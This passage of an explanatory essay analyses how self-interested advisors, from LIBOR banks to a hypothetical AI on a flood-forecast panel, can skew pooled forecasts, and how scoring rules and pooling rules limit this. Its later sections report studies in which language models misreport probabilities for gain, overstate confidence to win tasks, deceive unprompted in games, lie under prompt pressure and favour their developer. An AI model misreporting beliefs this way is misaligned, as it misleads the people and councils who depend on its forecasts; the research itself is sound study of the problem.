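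As on the flood panel, a bank whose quote didn't count could still move the average by changing which other quotes counted. One bank could move the dollar rate by up to an eighth of the gap between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest of the other fifteen quotes. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, call it a common misconception that a single bank couldn't manipulate the rate. In their example from the seven-bank Australian dollar panel on 29 June 2012, if the bank with the lowest quote had instead matched the highest, the rule would still have discarded its quote, but the average would have risen by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A trader who profited from a higher rate could therefore want the bank to submit a quote too high to count.

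### Two reasons to misreport

The regulator found that Barclays misreported for two reasons, one of which was trading profit. Between January 2005 and July 2008, the staff who submitted its dollar quotes took account of requests from its derivatives traders, who knew each day how much a one-basis-point move would earn or cost them. Some requests came from traders at other banks, and Barclays also tried to influence other banks' submissions, mainly for the euro equivalent, EURIBOR.

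*Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* (2019) cites the regulator's count of at least 173 trader requests for dollar quotes up to May 2009, and calculates that this equals only about 1% of the quotes Barclays submitted in that time. The changes could also be small. In March 2006, a Barclays submitter told a trader who wanted a low three-month rate that the quote would be at least half a basis point lower than otherwise.

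The other reason was reputation, because a bank that admitted to paying a high rate during the financial crisis looked as if it might be in trouble. Newspapers had noticed that Barclays's quotes were higher than other banks', and senior managers worried about the publicity. Between September 2007 and May 2009, managers below them told the submitters to lower the quotes. Barclays believed that other banks were already submitting quotes that were too low, and its own quotes stayed relatively high even after the instructions.

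Only the trading motive led to strategic shading in the sense used for the flood panel, because the traders wanted to move the pooled figure. A bank worried about its reputation would have lowered its own quote even if the pooled figure had stayed the same.

### How much the quotes distorted the rate

Eisl and colleagues estimated how far banks could have moved three-month rates between January 2005 and June 2012, taking the other banks' actual quotes as given.

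| Benchmark | Banks on the panel | One bank's average effect | Three banks' average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

The panel sizes are those at the end of the period. Changes this small could still be very profitable. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million from a one-basis-point movement. The median would have cut the effects by about a third, and the plain mean would have made them larger.

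These figures describe what banks could have done. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, estimates what they did, using a model in which each bank weighs its trading position and its reputation against the drawbacks of lying. Bonaldi uses the model to infer the banks' true borrowing costs from their quotes alone. By this estimate, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, an honest dollar rate would have been at least 25 basis points higher on average than the published one. Banks quoted low mainly to protect their reputations. Bonaldi found no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, although the regulator's notice shows that traders were already making requests. Those requests presumably had too little effect to show up in the average.

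The estimate depends on the assumption that every bank on the panel had the same average borrowing cost over time, which is questionable in a crisis that hit some banks much harder than others. But two other measures of banks' borrowing costs, neither based on LIBOR quotes, also suggest that the published rate was too low.

The economist Thomas Youle made a smaller estimate, putting the downward bias at eight basis points between 2007 and 2009, according to *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017). Bonaldi says Youle's method measures only the trading motive, so it would miss most of the distortion if reputation was the main cause.

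A distortion of 25 basis points is more than fifty times what one bank could typically achieve, and about seventeen times what three could. A distortion that large was possible because most of the panel had the same reason to quote low. If all sixteen banks quote 25 basis points below the truth, the trimmed mean and the median are both 25 basis points too low. Trimming limits the influence of a few banks that differ from the rest, but it can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. A council that filled most of its panel with AIs trained to sound reassuring would have the same problem.

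### How far the comparison with forecasts holds

LIBOR resembles a forecasting panel in that experts with something to gain submitted judgements that nobody could check at the time. A flood forecast can eventually be checked against whether the river overtopped the wall, whereas a bank's claim about a loan it hadn't asked for never could be. But a ten-year flood forecast may take ten years to resolve, so the council would have to judge the AI on other questions that resolve sooner.

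The banks were also answering different questions, since each reported its own borrowing costs. A bank in trouble could honestly submit a much higher quote than a healthy one. The nine flood experts are all estimating the same probability, so if they disagree widely, at least some must be missing information or misreporting.

Louis and colleagues' model resembles LIBOR more closely than Guo and Kong's does in one respect, which is that every bank on the panel had a stake. But it predicts absurdly high or low quotes, which the banks didn't submit. The model has no penalty for lying, whereas a bank that submitted a ridiculous quote risked its reputation and a fine. An AI advisor might exaggerate more freely than a bank if its supplier faced no such penalty, or about as cautiously if the supplier wanted to keep the contract.

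AI suppliers could have the same reputation motive. A firm might tune its system's reports to look calm or to agree with well-known experts, even if those reports had no effect on the panel's forecast. Changing the pooling rule wouldn't help, because the firm would benefit from the report itself. The remedy for LIBOR was to delay publication. Since April 2013, individual banks' quotes have become public only after three months, when they are much weaker evidence of which banks are currently in trouble.

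## Paying for accuracy when the advisor has a stake

A flood forecast, unlike a LIBOR quote, can eventually be checked, so a council can charge its experts for inaccuracy. How well this works depends on the size of the charge relative to what the AI gains from a higher or lower forecast.

### Why the first exaggeration is almost free

The Brier score, as a proper scoring rule, makes honesty best for an AI that cares about nothing else. If the AI believes the probability of a flood is *q* and reports *r*, it expects a penalty of

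*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The AI can't change the first term, so the price of a misreport is the square of its size.

Now suppose the AI gains *c* for each unit by which the pooled forecast rises, so *c* is what it would gain if the forecast went from 0 to 1. It has weight *w* in a linear pool, and the council multiplies the Brier penalty by *b*. Exaggerating by *d* gains the AI *cwd* and costs it *bd*². The difference is largest when

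*d* = *cw*/(2*b*)

and this moves the pooled forecast by *cw*²/(2*b*).

The AI's gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration and the penalty grows with its square, so a small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty. On the flood panel, let *c* be 1 and *b* be 0.5. Exaggerating by 0.01 gains the AI 0.0011 and incurs a penalty of 0.00005. The AI does best when it exaggerates by 0.111 and reports 0.511, which raises the mean from 0.350 to 0.362. With no penalty it would report 1 and raise the mean to 0.417, so the penalty removes about four-fifths of the distortion. Doubling *b* halves the remaining distortion, but no finite *b* eliminates it.

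These numbers are favorable to the council. Suppose the construction firm would earn $1 million from the barrier, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises its chance of winning the contract by one percentage point. To hold the shift to 0.012, the council would need a maximum penalty of $500,000 on a single forecast. If the maximum were $10,000, the AI would report 1, just as it would without any scoring.

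The shift grows with the square of *w*, so giving the AI extra weight makes the problem much worse. An AI that counts three times as much as each human exaggerates by 0.273 and moves the forecast by 0.074, six times as far as it would with equal weight.

A belief-driven AI is easier to keep honest. Suppose its loss is the squared distance between the pooled forecast and its belief of 0.40. The mean under honest reporting is only 0.05 from that belief, so moving the forecast slightly closer reduces the loss very little. With the same penalty, the AI exaggerates by 0.011.

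### The same payment under other pooling rules

In the next table, *c* stays at 1, *b* stays at 0.5, and each AI knows the human reports. Both AIs believe the probability is 0.40, but one gains from a higher forecast and the other from a lower one.

| Pooling rule | Honest forecast | AI that wants a higher forecast: report | Result | AI that wants a lower forecast: report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
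| Mean | 0.350 | 0.511 | 0.362 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Median | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Mean without top and bottom report | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.257 | 0.330 |
| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.01–0.99 | 0.344 | 0.502 | 0.354 | 0.010 | 0.248 |
| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.001–0.999 | 0.344 | 0.999 | 0.542 | 0.001 | 0.203 |

Under the median, the AI that wants a lower forecast reports 0.30 instead of 0.40. It takes a penalty of 0.005 and lowers the forecast by 0.05, four times as far as it could profitably move the mean. The penalty restrains it under the mean because the forecast moves by only a ninth of each misreport. Under the median, the AI's report is itself the forecast between 0.30 and 0.35, so any change it makes within that range moves the forecast by the same amount.

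The AI needs to know where its report will rank to exploit the median. If it has no idea, it has a one in nine chance of being the middle expert, so a small misreport moves the expected median by a ninth of the misreport's size, just as it would move the mean. Sealed reports therefore help a council more if it uses the median.

A large enough penalty would stop this AI from misreporting at all. It has to lower its report from 0.40 to 0.35 before the median moves, and once *b* reaches 5, it loses more by doing so than it can gain by going further. But if its belief were 0.33, already between the two middle humans, a small misreport would be profitable again. Payments also fix a weakness of the median, which lets an AI on the high side report 0.99 at no cost. Here that report would cost it 0.17.

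The Brier score works badly with the logarithmic pool because the AI expects to lose at most 0.18 by reporting 1, while an extreme report can move the pool almost anywhere. Even clipping reports to 0.01–0.99 stops only an AI that wants a higher forecast, because its belief of 0.40 is closer to 0 than to 1 and it therefore expects to lose less by lying downward.

A logarithmic score suits this pool better. It charges the forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the penalty has no upper limit. As Metaculus explains, going from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if the event happens and costs 2.3 if it doesn't. With this penalty scaled by 0.5, a report of 0.999 would cost the AI 1.74 on average and raise the pooled forecast by only 0.198. Its best report is about 0.45, which moves the forecast by 0.005. (For small misreports at this belief, the logarithmic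 penalty is about twice as severe as the Brier one, which accounts for part of the improvement.)

### No budget buys complete honesty

A cleverer payment might do better than the Brier score, but none can remove manipulation entirely. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, also use the example of a city deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. They prove that if the decision depends at all on the experts' reports, and the experts have stakes of their own, then for any finite budget there are beliefs that lead to a distorted decision, even if the city redesigns its decision rule and its payments together.

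When spending rises in a straight line with the mean forecast, the smallest distortion the city can guarantee is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

(*γ*/*β*) × (*ℓ*²/*n*)

where *γ* is the total size of the experts' stakes, *β* is the budget, *ℓ* is how steeply spending responds to the forecast, and *n* is the number of experts. The panel formula has the same pattern. If the council splits a budget equally among *n* experts, each expert's penalty shrinks in proportion to *n*, but each expert's effect on the mean, squared, shrinks faster. Adding experts therefore reduces manipulation without costing more, until the payments get too small for anybody to bother forecasting well.

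The adaptive-payment mechanism comes close to this limit. It penalizes errors most in the range where a report has the most effect on the decision. If spending responds only to forecasts between 0.20 and 0.50, a misreport inside that range costs more than one of the same size outside it. For a plain mean, every part of the scale matters equally and the mechanism reduces to the Brier score. In one example, 20 experts share a budget of $5 million, and an expert who reports 0.90 receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't.

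"Close" refers to how the distortion grows with stakes, budget and panel size. With nine experts, the proven upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 25,000, so the theorem is a poor guide to the size of the distortion on a particular panel.

Payments work worst when a small change in the forecast can change the decision. If the council builds the barrier when the mean is at least one in three, the landowner's AI can stop the barrier by reporting just under 0.25. With *b* at 0.5, this lie costs the AI 0.011, and it would presumably pay many times that. If the honest mean had been 0.334, the lie would have cost almost nothing. Wüthrich and colleagues show that when the decision rule has a jump like this, the chance of building can be wrong by at least one-sixteenth, however small the stakes and however large the budget.

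Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that a decision maker at such a threshold is indifferent between the two choices, so a small misreport that tips the decision does little harm. This argument holds if one in three is where the barrier's benefits really begin to exceed its cost, but not if the council picked the number because it sounded reasonable.

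### Subtracting a known stake

The theorem assumes that the city doesn't know the experts' stakes. If the city knows them, it can subtract them from what it pays. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall whether to hold a ceremony in the park. The mayor pays the forecaster for accuracy and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's choice. The forecaster's total payoff is then an ordinary proper score, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly.

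The flood council would charge the construction firm *c* times the pooled forecast on top of the Brier penalty. A rough estimate of the stake is much better than none. If the council estimates *c* as 1 when it is actually 1.2, a stake of 0.2 remains. The AI then exaggerates by 0.022, which moves the mean by 0.002.

This works only if the firm agrees, and an expert who stands to lose money overall will decline to forecast. Compensating an expert whose interests directly oppose the council's could cost as much as the stake. Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose stakes are small or aligned with the decision maker's, or who can't refuse, such as employees. The council can choose an expert with a small stake whenever it can buy a forecast from a firm that doesn't build barriers.

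### Bribes, and a test with loans in Uganda

Paying for honesty is also affordable when the expert's stake is a bribe. In the model, a construction firm offers an expert a share of everything the city spends on the barrier. The firm therefore pays the expert a share even of spending that would have happened anyway, while a small bribe raises spending only a little. If the accuracy payments are large enough, no bribe earns back its cost, and the experts report honestly.

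Wüthrich and colleagues consider a city that will spend between $30 million and $130 million, and a firm that makes a 5% profit on that spending. A budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough, which comes to about $11 million for nine experts, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. The result also requires the city to spend something whatever the forecast, and the bribe to be based on all the city's spending. A firm that paid only for spending above $30 million would avoid much of the cost.

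It doesn't cover an AI that the construction firm built and tuned. The firm owns the forecast and has nobody to bribe, so the AI's stake counts as intrinsic and the earlier theorem applies.

The loan simulation tests whether such payments leave a decision maker better off. It draws on a study of 79 farmers in four Ugandan villages who received loans of about $80. Their neighbours estimated each farmer's chance of repaying, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full. The simulated lender uses neighbours' forecasts to set the size of each loan, earns 20% if it is repaid, and loses the full amount if it is not. Someone with a stake in the loan, such as a friend of the borrower, gains 10% of it and may bribe the neighbours.

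Lending the full amount to everyone earns 2% on average. With 500 forecasters per borrower, the lender's best return after paying them is 5%. With ten, it is 1.9%, slightly less than lending without forecasts, although a lending rule that responds less steeply to the forecasts does earn more than 2%. These figures show only whether honest reports are worth paying for. The simulation sets payments high enough for the theory to guarantee honest reports, then assumes that forecasters report honestly. The villagers in the original study worked under different payment schemes.

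### Contests with a single prize

Many organisers would rather give one large prize to the best forecaster than small payments to all, but a single prize encourages even an expert with no stake in the decision to misreport. Suppose the council gives a prize to whoever has the best Brier score on the flood question. If the AI honestly reports 0.40, it can't win, because the human who reported 0.50 beats it if there is a flood and the human who reported 0.20 beats it if there isn't. It reports 0.19 instead, because that wins if there is no flood, which it thinks has a 60% chance, while reporting 0.51 would win only if there is one, a 40% chance.

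*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. The paper proves that if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy.

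Their remedy is a lottery in which each of the *n* experts starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organiser then adjusts that chance by 1/*n* times the difference between the expert's score and the average score of the others. On the flood panel, an honest AI expects an 11.2% chance of winning, and an AI that reports 1 expects 7.2%. However, even a brilliant forecaster can never have more than a 2/*n* chance in a single lottery. With many independent questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

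The lottery does not remove the incentive to misreport that a stake creates. For each of nine experts, it works like a Brier penalty with *b* equal to a ninth of the prize, so the council would need a prize of 4.5 times *c* to match the modest protection in the table.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by misreporting in a contest without a lottery, even if the contest has many questions, which organizers often assume are enough to make everyone honest. Suppose one contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance, while the rest know nothing and say 50%. If the others are roughly honest, the leader improves its chance of winning by saying 70%, because a less variable total score protects its lead. A much better AI competing for rank might therefore hide some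 of what it knows. Two contestants who are unsure which of them is better, however, will report almost honestly.

As a compromise, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's scores relative to the other forecasters, squares the total, and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares. It calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Sylvain writes in *New Tournament Scoring* that dividing the money in proportion to the unsquared totals would have spread it too thinly. In past tournaments, the squared rule would have given the top forecaster 21% of the money on average, compared with 41% under the previous system.

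Misreporting in a contest doesn't always make the pooled forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of misreported forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones, presumably because exaggeration offsets the average's pull towards the middle. But a council that wants more extreme forecasts can make honest reports more extreme itself, by an amount it chooses.

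### What counts as payment for an AI

A language model has no use for money, so its incentive for accuracy has to come from elsewhere, most directly from the reward in training. Rewarding a model only for being right doesn't penalize overconfidence, as Xu and colleagues note, and developers now often use proper scores instead. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on real events and improved its Brier score by 27%.

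A proper score can stop being proper inside the training software. GRPO, a common training method, has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the probability the model learns to report. If the model's answers cluster around 0.40, their Brier scores vary about one and a half times as much when the flood comes as when it doesn't, so the division makes the model learn less from floods relative to non-floods. By the paper's formula, a model whose evidence supports 0.40 then learns as if the right answer were about 0.31. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer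 who checked only for correct answers could miss the problem.

A supplier could also add a stake during training. If it trained its AI on the Brier score plus a small bonus for high flood forecasts, the AI would learn to exaggerate by the bonus rate divided by 2*b*, without considering any council. The council can't see the training, but it can pay or charge the supplier, so the *c* and *b* that matter usually refer to the supplier's money.

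For many suppliers, the main reward is a high ranking. Metaculus bars bots from prizes unless a contest's rules say otherwise, so their makers compete mainly for publicity. Because most of the publicity goes to the winner, a ranking has the same faults as a single prize.

A council might also reward accuracy with continued use, raising an expert's weight after good forecasts and lowering it after bad ones. Whether this encourages honesty depends on how the council updates the weights and what the experts want. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that experts who want a high weight report honestly if the council cuts weights by the squared error, but not if it cuts them by the plain distance between forecast and outcome. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives examples in which experts who care about their share of the total weight gain influence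 by misreporting under the standard updating rules.

Suppliers who think years ahead are even harder to keep honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) gives a method that keeps such experts approximately honest. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) made honesty exactly optimal by repeating the lotteries every round, and the council still does nearly as well in the long run as if it had always followed the best expert. All these results assume that experts want only to be chosen again, but a construction firm may willingly give up the council's future business to get one barrier built.

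### Events that resolve too late

The firm gets its contract this year, but the flood question may take ten years to resolve. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, a penalty ten years away counts only 39% as much as an immediate one, and the AI's best exaggeration rises from 0.111 to 0.288. If the firm also thinks there is a 50% chance that it will no longer exist by then, the AI reports 0.98 and moves the mean by 0.064, almost as far as with no penalty. The council could reduce this effect by taking a deposit in advance and paying interest on it.

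Scoring early can be worse than scoring late, because a flood in the second year would settle the question at once, but a "no" can't be confirmed until the tenth. If the council dropped the question after two years, the AI would be penalized only if the flood had come, so it would do best to report a flood probability of 1. Metaculus handles the same problem by counting the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros in the forecaster's average. The question should also be about how high the river rises, because if the council builds the barrier, nobody may ever learn whether the old wall would have held.

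Developers who train forecasting models mostly avoid questions that take a long time to resolve. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train on events due to resolve the next day, and even then discard about 36% of the questions because no outcome is available in time. An AI trained this way has never received a reward for a ten-year forecast. The council could ask for one-year forecasts as well, but a ten-year risk of 0.40 is only about 0.05 a year if the risk is constant, so several years without a flood would be only weak evidence that the AI had exaggerated. Some payment schemes need no outcome because they compare the experts' reports with one another.

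## Whether language models exaggerate as advisors

The calculations so far assume that an AI advisor has a target for the pooled forecast and works out which report will produce it. Researchers have begun testing whether language models behave this way when they can gain from a misleading answer. The largest of these tests uses a model from economics in which an advisor talks to a single decision maker and gets no reward for accuracy.

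### What a biased advisor can credibly say

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the model in 1982. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver chooses an action after reading the sender's message. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Economists call this cheap talk because the sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver can't check it.

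Suppose the council consults only the AI, which believes the flood probability is 0.40 and wants the council to act as if it were 0.52, a bias of 0.12. If the council takes reports at face value, the AI reports 0.52. If the council expects this and subtracts 0.12, the AI reports 0.64 to get the same result, and the council then has to subtract 0.24. Each correction gives the AI a reason to exaggerate more, so the council can't believe any exact number it reports.

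A vaguer message can be believable. With a bias of 0.12, the AI can credibly tell the council whether the probability is above or below 0.26. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the council will act on the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.13 for "below" and 0.63 for "above". An AI that believes 0.40 would like the council to act on 0.52, which is closer to 0.63 than to 0.13, so it truthfully answers "above". The boundary is 0.26 because an AI that believed exactly that would like 0.38, halfway between the two actions.

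A smaller bias leaves room for more messages. Each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, and they all have to fit between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of ranges is

*N* = −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number

| Bias | Most messages possible | What an AI that believes 0.40 can convey | Action the council takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Between 0.331 and 0.514 | 0.423 |
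| 0.04 | 4 | Between 0.180 and 0.510 | 0.345 |
| 0.08 | 3 | Above 0.347 | 0.673 |
| 0.12 | 2 | Above 0.260 | 0.630 |

The ranges are widest at the top because an advisor that always wants a higher action is least believable when it gives a high number.

### Models state the truth plus their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran this game with language models as senders. They gave each model the true number, its bias and the payoff formula, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The original plan covered four models, five biases from 0 to 0.12, 200 true numbers and three versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers later added some further prompts and four reasoning models, which work through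 a problem at length before answering, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

The models gave exact numbers instead of ranges. With no bias, every model reported the true number. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01, and larger biases produced the same pattern. At a bias of 0.12, the models' messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything). The most informative messages that theory allows would score 0.18. The models' average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

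It made little difference whether the researchers told the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest. The 99.5% figure covers all three prompts, so nearly all reports under the honesty prompt must have included the bias too. The models may not have been lying, though, because the researchers asked for a message rather than the true number. A model that sent 0.52 may have been recommending an action of 0.52. A council that asks explicitly for a probability might get an answer closer to what the model believes.

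Adding the bias gained the models nothing, because the receiver was a statistical program that learned from the messages how to subtract it. Answering in ranges would have left the models worse off against this receiver. At a bias of 0.12, their average squared distance from the action they wanted would have risen from 0.014 to 0.050. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would be vague when vagueness helps them.

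### Whether the models could have been vaguer

Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory allows, to test whether they could work out the ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated a correct range.

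A second hint gave an impossibly high number of ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated a range from the correct set in 9–35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been producing ranges to fit whatever number it was given. The formula is also a textbook result that was probably in the models' training data, so even Gemini may have recalled it.

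An error in the researchers' software at first hid these results. The software read the first number in each message and converted it into the receiver's action with a single formula. This worked while the models sent bare numbers, but with the hint some wrote "Interval 7" and others wrote that the number lay between 0.51 and 0.74. The software read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had given the seven ranges correctly in 80% of its messages, but the software counted only two ranges in use. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed this by converting each type of message separately, and also checked the raw text against the correct ranges. The main result, that models add their bias to the truth, comes from the bare numbers and doesn't depend on the correction.

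### What an added bias does to a pooled forecast

In cheap talk, exact numbers lose their credibility because the receiver reinterprets them. A pooling rule uses every report as given, so an AI can move the forecast by misreporting. When the forecast is the mean of *n* equally weighted reports, adding a bias *b* to one report shifts it by *b*/*n*. On a panel of nine, an AI that adds 0.12 to its report raises the forecast by about 0.013.

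| Pooling rule | AI reports 0.40 | AI adds its bias and reports 0.52 | Highest forecast the AI could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.417 |
| Median | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Mean without top and bottom report | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Logarithmic pool, clipped to 0.01–0.99 | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.478 |

Under the mean, an AI that wanted the pooled forecast to be 0.52 would do best to report 1, which would move the forecast five times as far as reporting 0.52. A model that only added its bias would therefore move an average much less than it could. It could still raise the median on the split panel by the full 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52.

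A council that knew the bias could subtract it before pooling. In the experiment, the researchers chose the bias and told the model what it was, but a construction firm wouldn't tell the council how it had tuned its AI, and the AI might have no exact figure for its own bias. The model in the experiment also had the true number, so it wasn't forecasting, and no other experts were involved. Other experiments address some of these differences.

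### Reporting high confidence to win work

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether a model would misreport a probability to earn a fee. A user either gives a task to an AI or does it personally, and the AI earns the fee if it gets the task, even if it then fails. There are two rounds, so a failure in the first can cost the AI its second fee. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that its chance of success was either 0.85 or 0.15, and it had to report one of those two numbers.

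When the true probability was 0.15, the model reported 0.85 in 56% of cases, but it reported a true probability of 0.85 correctly in 98% of cases. The model had the true probability, so overconfidence can't explain the false reports.

This kind of exaggeration is harder to correct than a constant bias. If easy and hard tasks were equally common, a report of 0.85 from this model would mean a real chance of about 0.60, but the user couldn't tell the honest reports from the false ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's misreporting eliminates 68% of what the user could have gained from an honest AI. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss. On a panel of nine, each false report of 0.85 would raise the mean by 0.078.

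The model still exaggerated less than it profitably could have. In situations where, under the theory, it should always report 0.85, it reported 0.85 on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated how easily it could fool the user. On average, it estimated a 68% chance of getting the task after a high report, when the actual chance was 100%.

The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling it how likely it was to be right. It answered each question once in the game and once outside it, which helps separate shading from ordinary overconfidence. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 in it. Its confidence was also less useful in the game for telling right answers from wrong ones. When its confidence was at least 0.90, it was correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

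These results are strong evidence that the model can misreport probabilities for gain, but weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted. The researchers told it to maximize its payoff and said it was a "strategic" agent, whose report needn't match its true probability. They also tested only one model, and its behavior depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt only described the payoffs, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth, and it understated its chances on easy tasks.

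### Misreporting without instructions to deceive

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) used no such role. They had 18 models play a simple game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose next. Nobody told the model to deceive or even to mention its choice.

Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in this game than in a version where nobody could win any points. The same eleven did so more often when the other player had yet to choose than when the message came too late to matter. The other seven showed neither effect, and the difference from the version without points held up under a stricter statistical test for only four of the eleven. Models that did better on a separate reasoning test tended to respond more strongly to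 the incentive. Many of the models are now old, so this link with reasoning may matter more for current advisors than the individual rates do.

A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced the misstatements in eight models, and GPT-4 Turbo stopped making them. The honesty prompt in the cheap-talk experiment had no comparable effect, possibly because a model that chose A and writes that it chose B is plainly lying, while a model that sends 0.52 may not be. If so, a council should ask its AI for "the probability you believe" instead of a recommendation or a general assessment.

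*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies more direct pressure. It uses prompts that push a model to lie, and asks three neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believes. Some of its more than 1,500 examples test whether a model will make up statistics, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers in 53.6% of cases. This shows that a model will often contradict its own belief when a prompt pushes it to, which is a concern if the AI's supplier writes the prompt.

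Users can also push a model away from its belief. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, gave small open models evidence from which the correct probability could be calculated exactly, then had a user insist on the opposite answer without new evidence. The larger of two Qwen models changed its answer 77% of the time and the smaller one 91%. Changing the style of the prompt or the user's prestige didn't change any answers. The models were under social pressure and had nothing to gain, but the landowner could also influence the panel this way, by arguing with the council's AI instead of supplying a biased one.

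Even the tone of a prompt can affect the number a model reports. In tests of three small open models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised the models' stated confidence without a matching rise in their internal probabilities. Telling the models to be well calibrated had no significant effect. A council that compares an AI's reports with and without a stake therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt's wording the same, or it may mistake the effect of tone for shading.

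*Value Leakage* (2026) tests the situation closest to that of the construction firm's AI. A user who is thinking of investing in the model's own developer asks the model how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. A low probability would favour the developer, but nobody tells the model to protect the developer's interests. A second model checks whether the first disclosed the conflict of interest. This design has a real forecast and a stake that the prompt doesn't spell out. But the user also hopes that the company will succeed, so a low probability could be an attempt to please the user. Asking about a rival company in the same words would help separate the two motives.

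### Whether models can exploit a rule

An AI with a stake also has to understand the pooling rule to exploit it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that whether models can do this depends heavily on how much the prompt explains. Models chose from a menu of truthful and misleading reports, under rules that determined how an auditor would check the reports. When the menu listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always followed the incentive, leaving things out under one rule and telling the truth under another. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

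A model that doesn't work out its best strategy therefore isn't necessarily honest. Even under the median, a belief-driven AI may exaggerate if it doesn't realise that exaggerating gains it nothing, much as people did in Karlsruhe. A council that uses the median could explain this to its AI.

Complex rules seem to make successful manipulation harder. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models on procedures that match participants to partners by their reported preferences. When models knew everyone's preferences, those that misreported under the easily manipulated Boston mechanism got better partners. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even when the right misreport should have helped. The mean is much simpler to exploit than either, since calculating the best report takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Models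 that can do university mathematics should have no trouble with this calculation once they know the rule and the other reports.

Developers can also train this skill. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make even a small model much better at choosing what to reveal to sway a receiver.

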